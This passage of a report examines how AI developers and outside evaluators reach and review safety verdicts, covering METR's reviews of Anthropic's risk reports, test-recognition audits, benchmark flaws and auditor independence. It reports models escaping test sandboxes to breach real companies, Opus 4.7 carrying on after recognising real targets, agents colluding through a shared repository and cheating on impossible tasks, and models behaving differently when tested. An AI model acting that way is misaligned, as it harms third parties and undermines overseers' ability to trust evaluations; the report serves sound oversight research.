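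Anthropic should have been more cautious in citing this trial as showing that Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5, whose users averaged 5.6 failures. The Opus 4.5 group had four days for the task, while the Opus 4.6 group had only three. Anthropic acknowledges this difference in the detailed results but not in the summary of its verdict. On a separate set of six computational biology tasks, Opus 4.6 was the first Anthropic model to cross the lower threshold on all of them.

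Even a fixed threshold can fail to cover the danger. AI R&D-4 requires full automation of a researcher's work. METR pointed out that AI could speed up progress enormously before then, if it wrote all the code and ran and analysed all the experiments while people chose only the direction. Anthropic has a higher threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, but in the February report it argued that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 was not close to full automation. METR was uncertain whether that was enough to show that the risk was low.

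### Testing against the clock

In the same system card, Anthropic says that its staff, under time pressure, used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that ran the model's own evaluations, analyse the results and fix problems. A misaligned model could have used this work to distort the tests of its abilities. Anthropic considered the risk insignificant for Opus 4.6, partly because it had found no evidence of dangerous goals. If the model had also worked on the tests for such goals, that reassurance would be partly circular. Anthropic warned that tight schedules may lead teams to accept code changes they don't fully understand.

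Outside testers had to work quickly too. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had one week to test Opus 4.6 for biological risks, and METR's tests of OpenAI's o3 were also hurried. Nobody knows whether more time would have changed either verdict.

A tight schedule can also lead a developer to release a model before publishing the argument that it is safe. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 before it published its sabotage risk report, which argues that the model is very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting on misaligned goals. METR received the report for official review on 11 February and published its assessment on 12 March, when customers had already been using the model for weeks. If METR had found a critical flaw, Anthropic could have restricted or withdrawn the model but not delayed its launch.

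### Cautious verdicts

Developers sometimes err on the side of caution when judging their own models. OpenAI's "cannot rule out" verdict on Astra was one example. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested multiple versions, including some without safety training, and based its assessment of dangerous capabilities on the highest scores any of them achieved. It also admitted that its case for a pass was "more tenuous than for any previous model".

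Anthropic had also made the AI research verdict less important in advance. When it released Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report that met the AI R&D-4 standard for every model more capable than that one, so that its safeguards would not depend on a subjective judgement. Reaching the threshold would have required that report and security that Anthropic already had in place, so a false pass would have changed little. This is a good way to limit the harm when a developer misjudges its own model, but it works only where the developer can put the safeguards in place whatever the verdict.

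In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz agreed with the decision to release the model under its existing safeguards, but he thought Anthropic's process was breaking down and was not on track to reliably get the right answer for Opus 5.

Six months later, Anthropic raised its risk ratings for two of the four threats it tracks, although neither went above "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). One of the increases came after Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers. The rating for automated research stayed at "low", but Anthropic said it was less confident in that rating because the model had saturated the company's best task-based tests.

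These examples suggest that companies sometimes report results that don't suit them. They are weaker evidence of restraint than a cancelled launch would be, because both companies still released the models.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has let METR examine its reasoning in more depth than a system card allows. METR published three such reviews between October 2025 and May 2026. The first two were *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). The third covered the part of Anthropic's February report that relied on the staff survey.

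| Subject of the review | Non-public evidence METR saw | METR's view of the conclusion | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to a checklist, one employee interview | Agreed that the risk was very low | The models might hide misaligned reasoning without having to write it down |
| Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible | The model may have recognised tests, and little evidence put a ceiling on its abilities |
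| Automated research by Opus 4.6 | Survey questions, summaries of the follow-ups, some internal monitoring results | Agreed that the risk was very low | Anthropic's evidence did not establish this |

In the first review, METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not rewarded the models for keeping bad intentions out of their written reasoning. Anthropic first answered that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An outsider who had only tested the models would have struggled to discover this.

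METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. It had completed only one interview before publication, and found no substantial inconsistencies. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had addressed some of the criticism.

In the second review, METR argued that Anthropic's alignment tests might have missed some misbehaviour. While measuring Opus 4.6's time horizon, METR had caught it cheating in 19 runs, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it had not checked the two models in the same way. The cheating was not severe, but if Anthropic's assessment had missed mild misbehaviour, it might also have missed something worse. METR was therefore uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to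 hide misaligned goals. Among other things, it recommended that Anthropic expand monitoring of its coding tool, Claude Code, from 10% to nearer 100%.

The third review was the most critical. METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. It agreed because of evidence that had emerged since the release, which included METR's own evaluations and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any key field. In the sabotage review, METR (2026) also said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

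Anthropic did not have this later evidence when it decided to release the model. METR's agreement therefore supports the verdict but not the way Anthropic reached it. Even when a verdict is correct, a developer that reached it on weak grounds could easily misjudge a more capable model by relying on them again.

METR's reviews were limited by what Anthropic chose to share, and in the pilot METR could not directly verify the company's estimates of the computing power used in training. Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication of both 2026 reviews. METR accepted this while the process was still a pilot but wanted to narrow the right later. Anthropic let METR say publicly that each review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if one never appeared. During the sabotage review, METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. The published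 review of automated research had no redactions, and in it METR said that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion.

METR also published two versions of each 2026 review, one based on the report as METR first received it and one that accounted for Anthropic's planned corrections. It recommends that readers use the first. The first version is useful because someone who read only the corrected report would not learn that Anthropic had miscounted its survey.

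METR's reviews do not cover every section. For example, METR did not assess the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an external review of the August report but had not done so when Mowshowitz (2026) commented on the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He wrote that in the Trust's place he would at least request one next time.

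## Looking back at past verdicts

METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports to assess whether the evidence supported the company's recent verdicts. A retrospective review takes place later, when more is known, to determine whether a past verdict was correct and, if not, why.

Suppose a developer passes a model in January because it completed none of the hacking tasks in a test. A retrospective review is meant to decide whether the model should have passed and, if not, which step in the reasoning failed. The review can draw on monitoring, incident response and replication, which have different purposes. Monitoring means watching the model in use for signs of trouble. If someone uses the model to break into a company in March, incident response means stopping the attack and repairing the damage. Replication means running the January tasks again to see whether the scores come out the same.

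### Why nobody knows how many passes are false

The examples in earlier sections used invented rates of false passes because nobody has measured the real rate for AI models. In Gujarat, back-checks provided that rate. Without something similar, developers can't check whether their verdicts are calibrated, meaning that models rated "very low" risk turn out to be dangerous as rarely as the rating implies. They also can't tell which tests or evaluators miss the most.

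Counting incidents doesn't give the rate of false passes. Suppose 100 models pass, eight of the passes are false, and only two of those eight lead to harm that anyone notices. Investigators who wait for incidents will review two passes, find both of them false, and learn almost nothing about the other 98. Reviewing 50 passes chosen at random would turn up about four false ones, if the reviewers could recognise them, which would give a rough estimate of the rate.

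Reviews of past verdicts are rare, partly because developers replace models within months. By the time new evidence arrives, the old verdict may seem irrelevant and the model may no longer be available to test. Developers usually keep raw results private, so outsiders can't reinterpret them. Harm is also hard to trace to a verdict. A criminal who used a model probably used other tools too, and investigators may never learn that a model was involved.

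The developer also has little to gain from a review of past verdicts. Confirming a pass changes nothing for it, while overturning one can bring bad publicity or legal trouble.

### Anthropic's search of its own test records

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The machines in these evaluations had internet access because Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about the setup. Until the search, both companies had believed the machines were offline, and the prompts told the models so.

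Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems, at a total of three organisations. The earliest incidents were in April. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. When Anthropic published its account on 30 July, it had made contact with two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

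The belief that the machines were offline was in effect a false pass for the test environment, and it lasted about three months. The evidence was in the logs all along, but a spot check would probably have missed it because only about one run in 23,500 led to a breach. A random sample of 1,000 runs had about a 4% chance of including one. Checking the machines' connections before the tests began would have been much easier, and Anthropic lists this among the precautions that could have prevented the incidents.

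Monitoring can catch this kind of problem far sooner. On 25 July, AISI started a test in which it deliberately gave models internet access. OpenAI (2026) reports that AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days later, and that AISI contained the activity within about an hour. AISI then identified 19 events in which models had gone beyond the scope of the test, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol.

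Irregular's misconfiguration affected more than one customer. On 29 July, two days after Anthropic alerted it, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet during a test and exploited a real website. An evaluator that works for several developers can make the same mistake for all of them, so an error in one of its verdicts is a good reason to check the others.

Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because its prompts had told the models that they were in a simulation. That explains much of the behaviour, but in all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that its target was real and carried on. A newer, unreleased model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic found this encouraging but warned that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

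A company that investigates itself has an incentive to favour the milder explanation. Anthropic was discussing an independent review in which METR would have access to all the transcripts. Anthropic's own review still led it to count these incidents towards the higher risk rating in its August report.

### Six days at OpenAI

While OpenAI was still investigating the Hugging Face attack, it let two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research examine it too. METR published their results on 26 August 2026 in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI wrote a separate report, which METR did not see before publication and did not check.

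OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym, on the assumption that each would work alone. That assumption failed because the agents shared an internal software repository that was not designed to keep users' activity separate. About 1,200 agents found one another through it and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack.

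OpenAI had already had a warning when heavy activity by agents caused an outage, and on 5 July it opened a security investigation. It paused some evaluations, dealt with a flaw that had given agents administrator access to the repository, and switched to a fresh copy. On 7 July it approved a restart. By the next day agents were communicating again, because they didn't need administrator access to leave messages.

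The approval of 7 July was in effect another pass verdict, and it proved wrong almost at once. A full retrospective review would ask what OpenAI knew when it gave that approval and why it considered the fix sufficient. METR recorded the sequence of events, but the seven questions it had agreed with OpenAI to answer did not cover the decision to restart. The agreement also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes worked.

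One of the seven questions, added at OpenAI's request, was whether the benchmark itself had contributed, and METR found that it had. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way, and agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. The agents worried that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, but it did not, so they could have got full marks by cheating. Anyone who took high scores from these runs at face value could have reached a false fail.

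OpenAI and METR had planned a two-day visit, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, for six days in total. The extra time gave them much better evidence. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the last visit they received 1,196, selected by a simpler search for agents that had used the message board. METR estimates that its final set covers the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, although many transcripts are missing small parts.

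Three people could not read that much material in six days, so they relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. One missed a lot of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, which could make bad behaviour look more innocent than it was.

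GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, making up about 5% of the agents involved. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but was not confident that it would have detected them. Greenblatt later wrote in a post that the analysis was often wrong or overconfident. Mother Jones quoted the post and called the investigation "not exactly a complete study". METR had said much the same and described its answers as preliminary.

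The investigators also could not query the main model in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. METR states that, apart from the redactions noted in the report, OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions.

METR also admits that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. Few evaluators discuss this pressure. The investigators stand by their main conclusions, but the admission helps readers decide how far to trust the report's tone and emphasis, where the effects of such pressure would be hardest to detect.

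### Errors in the measuring tools

A verdict can also turn out to be wrong because someone later finds a mistake in the test behind it. In March 2026, METR (2026) described an error in the software that it used to estimate time horizons. On the curve that METR fits to a model's results, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is:

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply the curve falls as tasks get longer. Until 3 March, the software penalised steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. For strong models, a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks. Then h is 8 hours if β is 1, but 11.3 hours if β is 0.8.

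Removing the penalty cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The old figures had overstated these models' capabilities, so the error would tend to cause false fails. For example, if the threshold were 13 hours, a model that METR had placed at 15 hours would fail before the correction, but a full 20% cut would lower its horizon to 12 hours and it would pass.

METR also tried other reasonable ways of analysing the same data, and some changed the results more than the mistake had. Leaving out publicly available tasks lowered the estimated time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to just over 7. METR also recalculated the estimate as if the model had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this record was strictly better, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9, because removing the failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper.

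METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction, and its published intervals already reflect this. A 20% correction would have given a decision-maker little reason to change a verdict based on the whole interval, but might have required changing one based only on the central estimate. In January, one of the time-horizon research's main authors had warned in a post for METR (2026) that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

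OpenAI found a more serious problem in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. It had created the set in 2024 because an earlier version contained tasks that models could not fairly be expected to solve. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks. Three developers examined each task, and OpenAI removed it if any one of them raised a serious objection. This screening removed 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI used the benchmark as one of several evaluations of whether its models had reached a "medium" level of risk from autonomy.

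In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported that the benchmark still had many flaws. OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the tasks. Some tests required a detail that was missing from the instructions, such as a particular function name, and others checked for features that the instructions did not include.

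OpenAI audited only tasks that a model had trouble with, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The flawed tasks number about 82, or 16% of the 500. If the other tasks were all sound, a model that solved all of them and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so the benchmark had almost no room left to measure further progress.

The flawed tests lowered scores and so made a false pass more likely, but OpenAI also found contamination, which raises scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and on one of them its written reasoning contained details from the software's later release notes. All the leading models OpenAI tested could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions from memory.

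The audit succeeded where the original screening had failed partly because reviewers could use the 64 later attempts by o3 to decide where to look. But relying on those attempts also made the audit one-sided. It was unlikely to find tests that inflate scores by accepting wrong solutions, because models pass such tests easily.

OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Even after a tool is corrected, someone still has to find the verdicts that relied on it and work out whether they would change.

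### Restricting claims when models recognise tests

Sometimes a test's only flaw is that the model detects that it is a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to decide what a developer can still claim in that case. It defines the evaluation differential as the rate of a behaviour in test-like conditions minus its rate in conditions that resemble ordinary use.

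Suppose a model schemes in 5% of test runs and the limit for a pass is 10%. If other evidence indicates that the rate is 20 percentage points higher in ordinary use, the differential is −20 points and the real rate is about 25%. The pass is then false, even though the 5% figure is accurate for the test runs.

Running more tests and averaging the results can't reveal whether a model behaves differently when it is tested. If evaluators mix tests and ordinary use equally and report only the average, a model that follows a safety rule in every test and never in ordinary use scores 50%. So does a model that follows the rule half the time in both.

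How well a claim holds up depends on what kind of claim it is. "The model can do this" still holds, because the model did it at least once. "The model does this 5% of the time" is weaker, because the rate may differ in use. "The rate is below the limit" can turn out to be false, particularly for deception and other behaviour that a model has an incentive to hide from a tester. If nobody can estimate the differential, Vishwarupe and colleagues say the developer should treat the claim as weakened until someone can.

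In TRACE, an audit procedure from Vishwarupe and colleagues, the auditor first writes down the exact claim. The auditor then runs the same tasks under conditions that resemble ordinary use, removes possible clues one at a time to see which ones change the behaviour, and publishes the original claim next to a restricted version. The researchers applied TRACE to four claims from three published episodes.

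| Episode | Original claim | What remains of it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a web research benchmark, BrowseComp, then found and used the answer key | The score reflects skill at web research | The model got this score on this benchmark, but its skill in ordinary research is uncertain |
| Anthropic found internal signs of test recognition in about 26% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, against under 1% of real conversations | The score reflects skill at software engineering | The score holds for the benchmark only |
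| The same method found such signs in 16% of a test for destructive coding | Destructive actions are rarer than some limit | The claim holds in the test, and any claim about ordinary use has to wait |
| OpenAI and Apollo trained models not to scheme, and covert actions in tests fell, but rose when researchers suppressed reasoning about being tested | Scheming is now rarer than some limit | Training reduced covert actions in tests, partly because models were more aware of being tested |

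Vishwarupe and colleagues worked from published reports, measured nothing themselves, and did not show that any of the four claims was false. The evidence is strongest in the OpenAI and Apollo case, because researchers changed what the models considered and the behaviour changed with it. Even there, the published report gives no limit for deciding whether the model should have passed.

The destructive coding case is weaker. Vishwarupe and colleagues call it a candidate for complete reversal, but their only evidence is that the model recognised the test. They write elsewhere that such recognition does not by itself show a change in behaviour, so "undetermined" would have been a better label.

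Deciding what counts as ordinary use is harder. If the developer alone decides, it can choose conditions in which the model behaves well, so Vishwarupe and colleagues want independent auditors or affected institutions to take part. Some tasks, such as elaborate invented scenarios in which a model could betray its developer, have no ordinary version. The framework then leaves the claim undetermined, so it may be least useful for some of the most important behaviour.

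### A registry of claims

Vishwarupe and colleagues also propose a registry in which every safety claim in a developer's system card gets its own identifier. Each entry would link the claim to the behaviour measured, the scoring method, the test conditions, the evidence, and any restriction an auditor has placed on the claim. Auditors could later revise one claim without rewriting the whole report. Safety institutes in several countries might eventually maintain a shared registry.

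Existing registers mostly record incidents. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs one that covers Anthropic's three breaches in an entry titled *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). Its AI-generated summary describes what went wrong. A registry of claims would also include passes that nobody has contradicted, which reviewers need to calculate the rate of contradicted passes. Anyone could also use it to find verdicts that relied on faulty tools, such as those that used METR's old estimates.

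To support routine reviews, each entry would also need an expiry date and an outcome. The table shows such an entry for Anthropic's belief that its test machines were offline, with an invented expiry rule.

| Item | What it records | Anthropic's test machines |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The exact verdict and what it covers | The machines have no internet access |
| Evidence | The tests, results and known doubts at the time | An understanding with Irregular about the setup |
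| Expiry date | When the verdict lapses, or which change ends it | After three months, or when anyone changes the environment |
| Later evidence | Whatever has emerged since | 141,006 runs reviewed, with breaches in six |
| Outcome | Correct, false pass, false fail or unknown, and the reason | False pass, caused by a misconfiguration |

Reviewing a past verdict on a model would require the full test setup and any results the evaluator left out. The developer would also need to keep a copy of the model for reviewers to test, which may conflict with security, as it did after the Hugging Face attack. An expiry date on the verdict would force a decision even if nothing had visibly gone wrong. Informal periods of validity, like the one DeepMind gave its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, are easy to forget.

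Reviewers will often have to record a verdict's outcome as "unknown", especially after a fail. If a developer adds strict safeguards and no harm follows, the safeguards may have worked or the model may never have been dangerous. Reviewers should also record whether the original reasoning was sound, separately from the outcome, as METR did for Opus 4.6.

### Hindsight and cost

People who know how a decision turned out tend to overestimate how predictable the result was. After the GPT-4o update was found to be sycophantic, the testers' vague unease looked like a clear warning. Reviewers can reduce this bias by judging the original evidence before they learn the outcome. They can also review verdicts that held up, because a warning sign that appears just as often before good verdicts doesn't help identify bad ones.

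A wrong verdict may still have been reasonable. If a developer passes 20 models and gives each a 5% chance of being dangerous, it should expect about one false pass, so a single one is no reason to criticise its judgement. Five or more would be grounds for criticism, because that would happen less than 1% of the time if the estimates were right and the models' risks were independent. Reviewers can make this comparison only if the developer wrote down its estimates beforehand.

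A lucky verdict can also look sound in hindsight. METR was reassured about Opus 4.6 partly because weeks of public use had passed without a major incident. That is fair evidence about harms that people would notice and report, but much weaker evidence about quiet intrusions, such as those by Anthropic's models that the two organisations had not detected.

The time and money required are a stronger objection to some kinds of review than to others. Anthropic found all three of its incidents within a day of starting to look, because it had kept its records and was asking a narrow question. The Hugging Face investigation took three people six days on site, used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI, and required time from at least nine OpenAI researchers during a crisis. It still did not explore the causes in training. The news site The Decoder reports that METR acknowledges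 a full investigation of an incident, including its root causes, could take weeks or months. METR suggests narrower investigations to establish the basic facts sooner.

To estimate the rate of false passes, reviewers could check a random sample of expired verdicts against existing records and later tests, and investigate causes only where a verdict turned out to be wrong. If they checked 30 passes and found no false ones, the 95% upper bound on the rate would be about 10%. That bound is too loose to certify anyone's methods, but a sample of 30 would be enough to reveal a problem as large as the one in Gujarat.

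## Proposals to change who selects, pays and checks evaluators

Reviews of past verdicts find errors only after developers have acted on the verdicts. Several proposed reforms aim to prevent errors by changing who selects, pays and checks evaluators. Evaluators now sign contracts with the companies whose products they test. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), a California lawmaker described this as a possible conflict of interest.

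### Company-wide audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, now heads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). The paper defines an audit as a third party verifying a developer's safety and security claims and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor must have deep, secure access to non-public information, so testing a released product as a customer would not count.

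Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate report on one model can mislead readers about the developer. For example, a company may run a well-controlled public chatbot alongside a riskier internal model with wider permissions. They also want each audit to state the conditions its conclusions depend on, and to lapse when those conditions change, as when the company loosens a filter.

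They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far readers can rely on an audit.

| Level | Main access | Length and rough cost | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–600,000 | Differences between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, deliberate concealment |
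| AAL-2, moderate | Some model internals, samples of training and test logs, full safety cases, staff interviews | Months, $1 million or more | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | All models, records and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | Several years, several million dollars a year | Compromised monitoring, collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, short-notice inspections, several independent teams | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways of evading checks |

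The costs are rough estimates. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for leading ones. They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

Stating the level would make it harder for a developer to present a brief test as a thorough one. At AAL-1, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value, so a pass provides almost no evidence about whether the company is concealing anything. Apollo's assessment at OpenAI has some features of AAL-2, such as access to training data and staff, but covers only agreed claims.

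The levels describe access and effort, and nobody appears to have measured whether audits at higher levels reach more accurate verdicts. Several of the paper's many co-authors work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which could gain work if developers adopted the plan. According to the paper, however, being listed as a co-author does not mean endorsing every claim.

The plan also calls for auditors to draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do, when a developer refuses access to evidence without a good reason. Withholding evidence would then count against a pass, which removes much of the benefit of doing it. The developer could still claim that security required the refusal, so the plan includes arbitration.

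Brundage and colleagues propose protecting auditors' independence by banning payment that depends on the result, separating audits from consulting, and limiting how much of an auditor's income can come from one client. Other industries often set that limit at 10% or 15%. An evaluator paid equally by six AI developers, with no other income, would get about 17% from each, which exceeds both limits. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit.

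At AAL-3, someone other than the developer would have to pay the evaluator. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, regulators, business customers and industry levies as possible sources of funding, but don't recommend any yet because evidence on them is limited.

Insurers have good reason to want accurate audits of the risks they cover. However, some are moving to exclude harm caused by AI from their policies, and according to the paper, insurance is likely to work best for ordinary operational risks. An insurer that doesn't cover a catastrophe has little reason to pay for an audit of how likely it is.

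### Pooled funding

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that developers pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for companies spending between $19 billion and $100 billion. A $10 million contribution would pay for about ten AAL-2 audits at the lowest cost Brundage and colleagues give.

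An independent non-profit would run the fund and decide who qualifies as an assessor. Assessors would rotate off a company after a set period and could report interference through a protected channel. This would make them less afraid of losing a client, because a developer that disliked a verdict could not cancel their next contract.

A central fund also paid the auditors in Gujarat, but the experiment combined this with random assignment and other changes. It therefore supports Koivula and Tlaie's plan better than it would support a fund that let developers choose their evaluators.

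The fund could still come to depend on its contributors. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, to convene the founders and provide the initial funding. If five companies contributed equally and one threatened to leave after a harsh verdict, the fund could lose 20% of its income. Under a compulsory levy, companies could not threaten to withdraw their money.

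Money also can't solve the problem of access, which even unpaid evaluators such as METR face. A fund's members would have to agree in advance to give access to whichever assessor the fund chose.

Developers have pooled money before, but for safety research. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* (2025) lists 11 recipients who together received more than $5 million. It is much easier for a company to accept paying for general safety research than paying for a verdict that could delay its next release.

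### Assigning the evaluator

An outside body could also assign evaluators without paying them itself. It would keep a list of qualified organisations and choose one for each test, ideally at random from those with the right expertise. Developers could not pick a lenient evaluator, so evaluators would gain nothing from a reputation for leniency. California is creating a registry of evaluators that could supply such a list.

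The closest precedent in AI is the US AI Safety Institute's approval of a private company, Scale AI, as an outside evaluator in February 2025. Scale AI's *first independent model evaluator for the USAISI* presents the arrangement as an efficient way for developers to have their models tested. Using it was voluntary, so developers could still shop around for evaluators. The institute is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

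Random assignment suits pollution audits because any competent auditor can measure the same pollutants. In AI evaluation, a team that specialises in biological weapons risks may be unable to judge whether a model is scheming. If only two organisations can run a particular test, each will expect about half the work, and the developer will know both well.

Developers would also want to reject assessors they considered a security risk. Some vetoes are reasonable, but each one gives the developer back some of the control that assignment was meant to remove. If one of five qualified evaluators is assigned at random and the developer can veto the two strictest, its chance of getting the most lenient one rises from 20% to 33%. Requiring a written reason for each veto, reviewed by the assigning body, would limit this.

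### Back-checks by a second evaluator

Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after Enron and other accounting scandals. The new body would set standards, inspect auditors' work and withdraw accreditation from those that broke the rules. It could check an audit by giving a second auditor the same access and having that auditor repeat the work. They also suggest measuring how often auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence.

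Back-checks exposed the false reports in Gujarat. In AI evaluation, they could catch both deliberate leniency and honest mistakes. They would also show roughly how often evaluators disagree, which nobody currently knows.

In AI, second opinions have mostly concerned developers' own work. For example, METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, and a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. No organisation appears to routinely back-check outside evaluators' verdicts.

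A second evaluation is most useful when the two evaluators make different mistakes. If each wrongly passes 20% of dangerous models and their errors are independent, both will pass only 4% of them. If they use the same tasks and harness, both could pass close to 20%. An inspector should therefore design some tests from scratch, and repeat others exactly to catch invented or mistaken scores.

The model may also respond differently to different evaluators. In August 2026, Transluce reported that models changed their behaviour depending on who they believed they were talking to, and tended to answer more cautiously when they believed it was an employee of an AI company (described in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). The effects were small on average, but they could make two honest evaluators disagree.

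Every back-check uses scarce staff and gives more people access to the developer's secrets. Checking a random sample of audits would limit both problems. Repeating one in five audits in full would add about 20% to the total cost, and repeating only the most important tests would cost less.

### Minimum conditions for evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum is an industry group that METR, Transluce, AVERI and others founded in December 2025. Its first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. According to Brundage and colleagues, evaluators must disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and their pay must not depend on what they find. They must also be free to choose their methods. AEF-1 covers disclosure of the evaluator's identity, the scope of the work, and any limits on access or publication.

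These terms would help an evaluator resist pressure during contract negotiations, because it could point to a common minimum instead of arguing for each protection separately. They would also help readers see where a developer had imposed limits.

In September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum published a letter with more than 100 signatories on evaluators who work inside AI companies. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control and have no other significant commercial business with the companies. It also asks developers to embed several organisations and let them share where their conclusions differ.

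The November agreements at OpenAI show how weak a voluntary standard can be. Transluce, a founding member of the forum, agreed not to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction is hard to reconcile with full editorial control, although Transluce disclosed it. An evaluator that insists on every condition may get no access, and the developer can approach another evaluator.

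*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that AEF-1 also has serious gaps. Its check on employment does not cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers. Evaluators must disclose ownership by a developer's competitor, but the standard does not expressly ban a competitor from controlling them. Evaluators' donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

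Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who has left an AI company and given his shares to his sister, who still works there. Their father invests in the company and funds the evaluator through a charity. During the evaluation, the sister offers her brother a highly paid job. Each tie might look minor on a disclosure form, but together they leave him with little reason to report a fail.

Clearer wording could fix several of these gaps, for example by requiring evaluators to disclose job offers and refuse evaluation work while an offer is pending. Bak-Coleman also raises the problem of future access, which disclosure can't solve. An evaluator that hopes to be given access again may soften its report, even if everyone knows about that hope. Only a right of access that doesn't depend on the developer's approval would remove that incentive.

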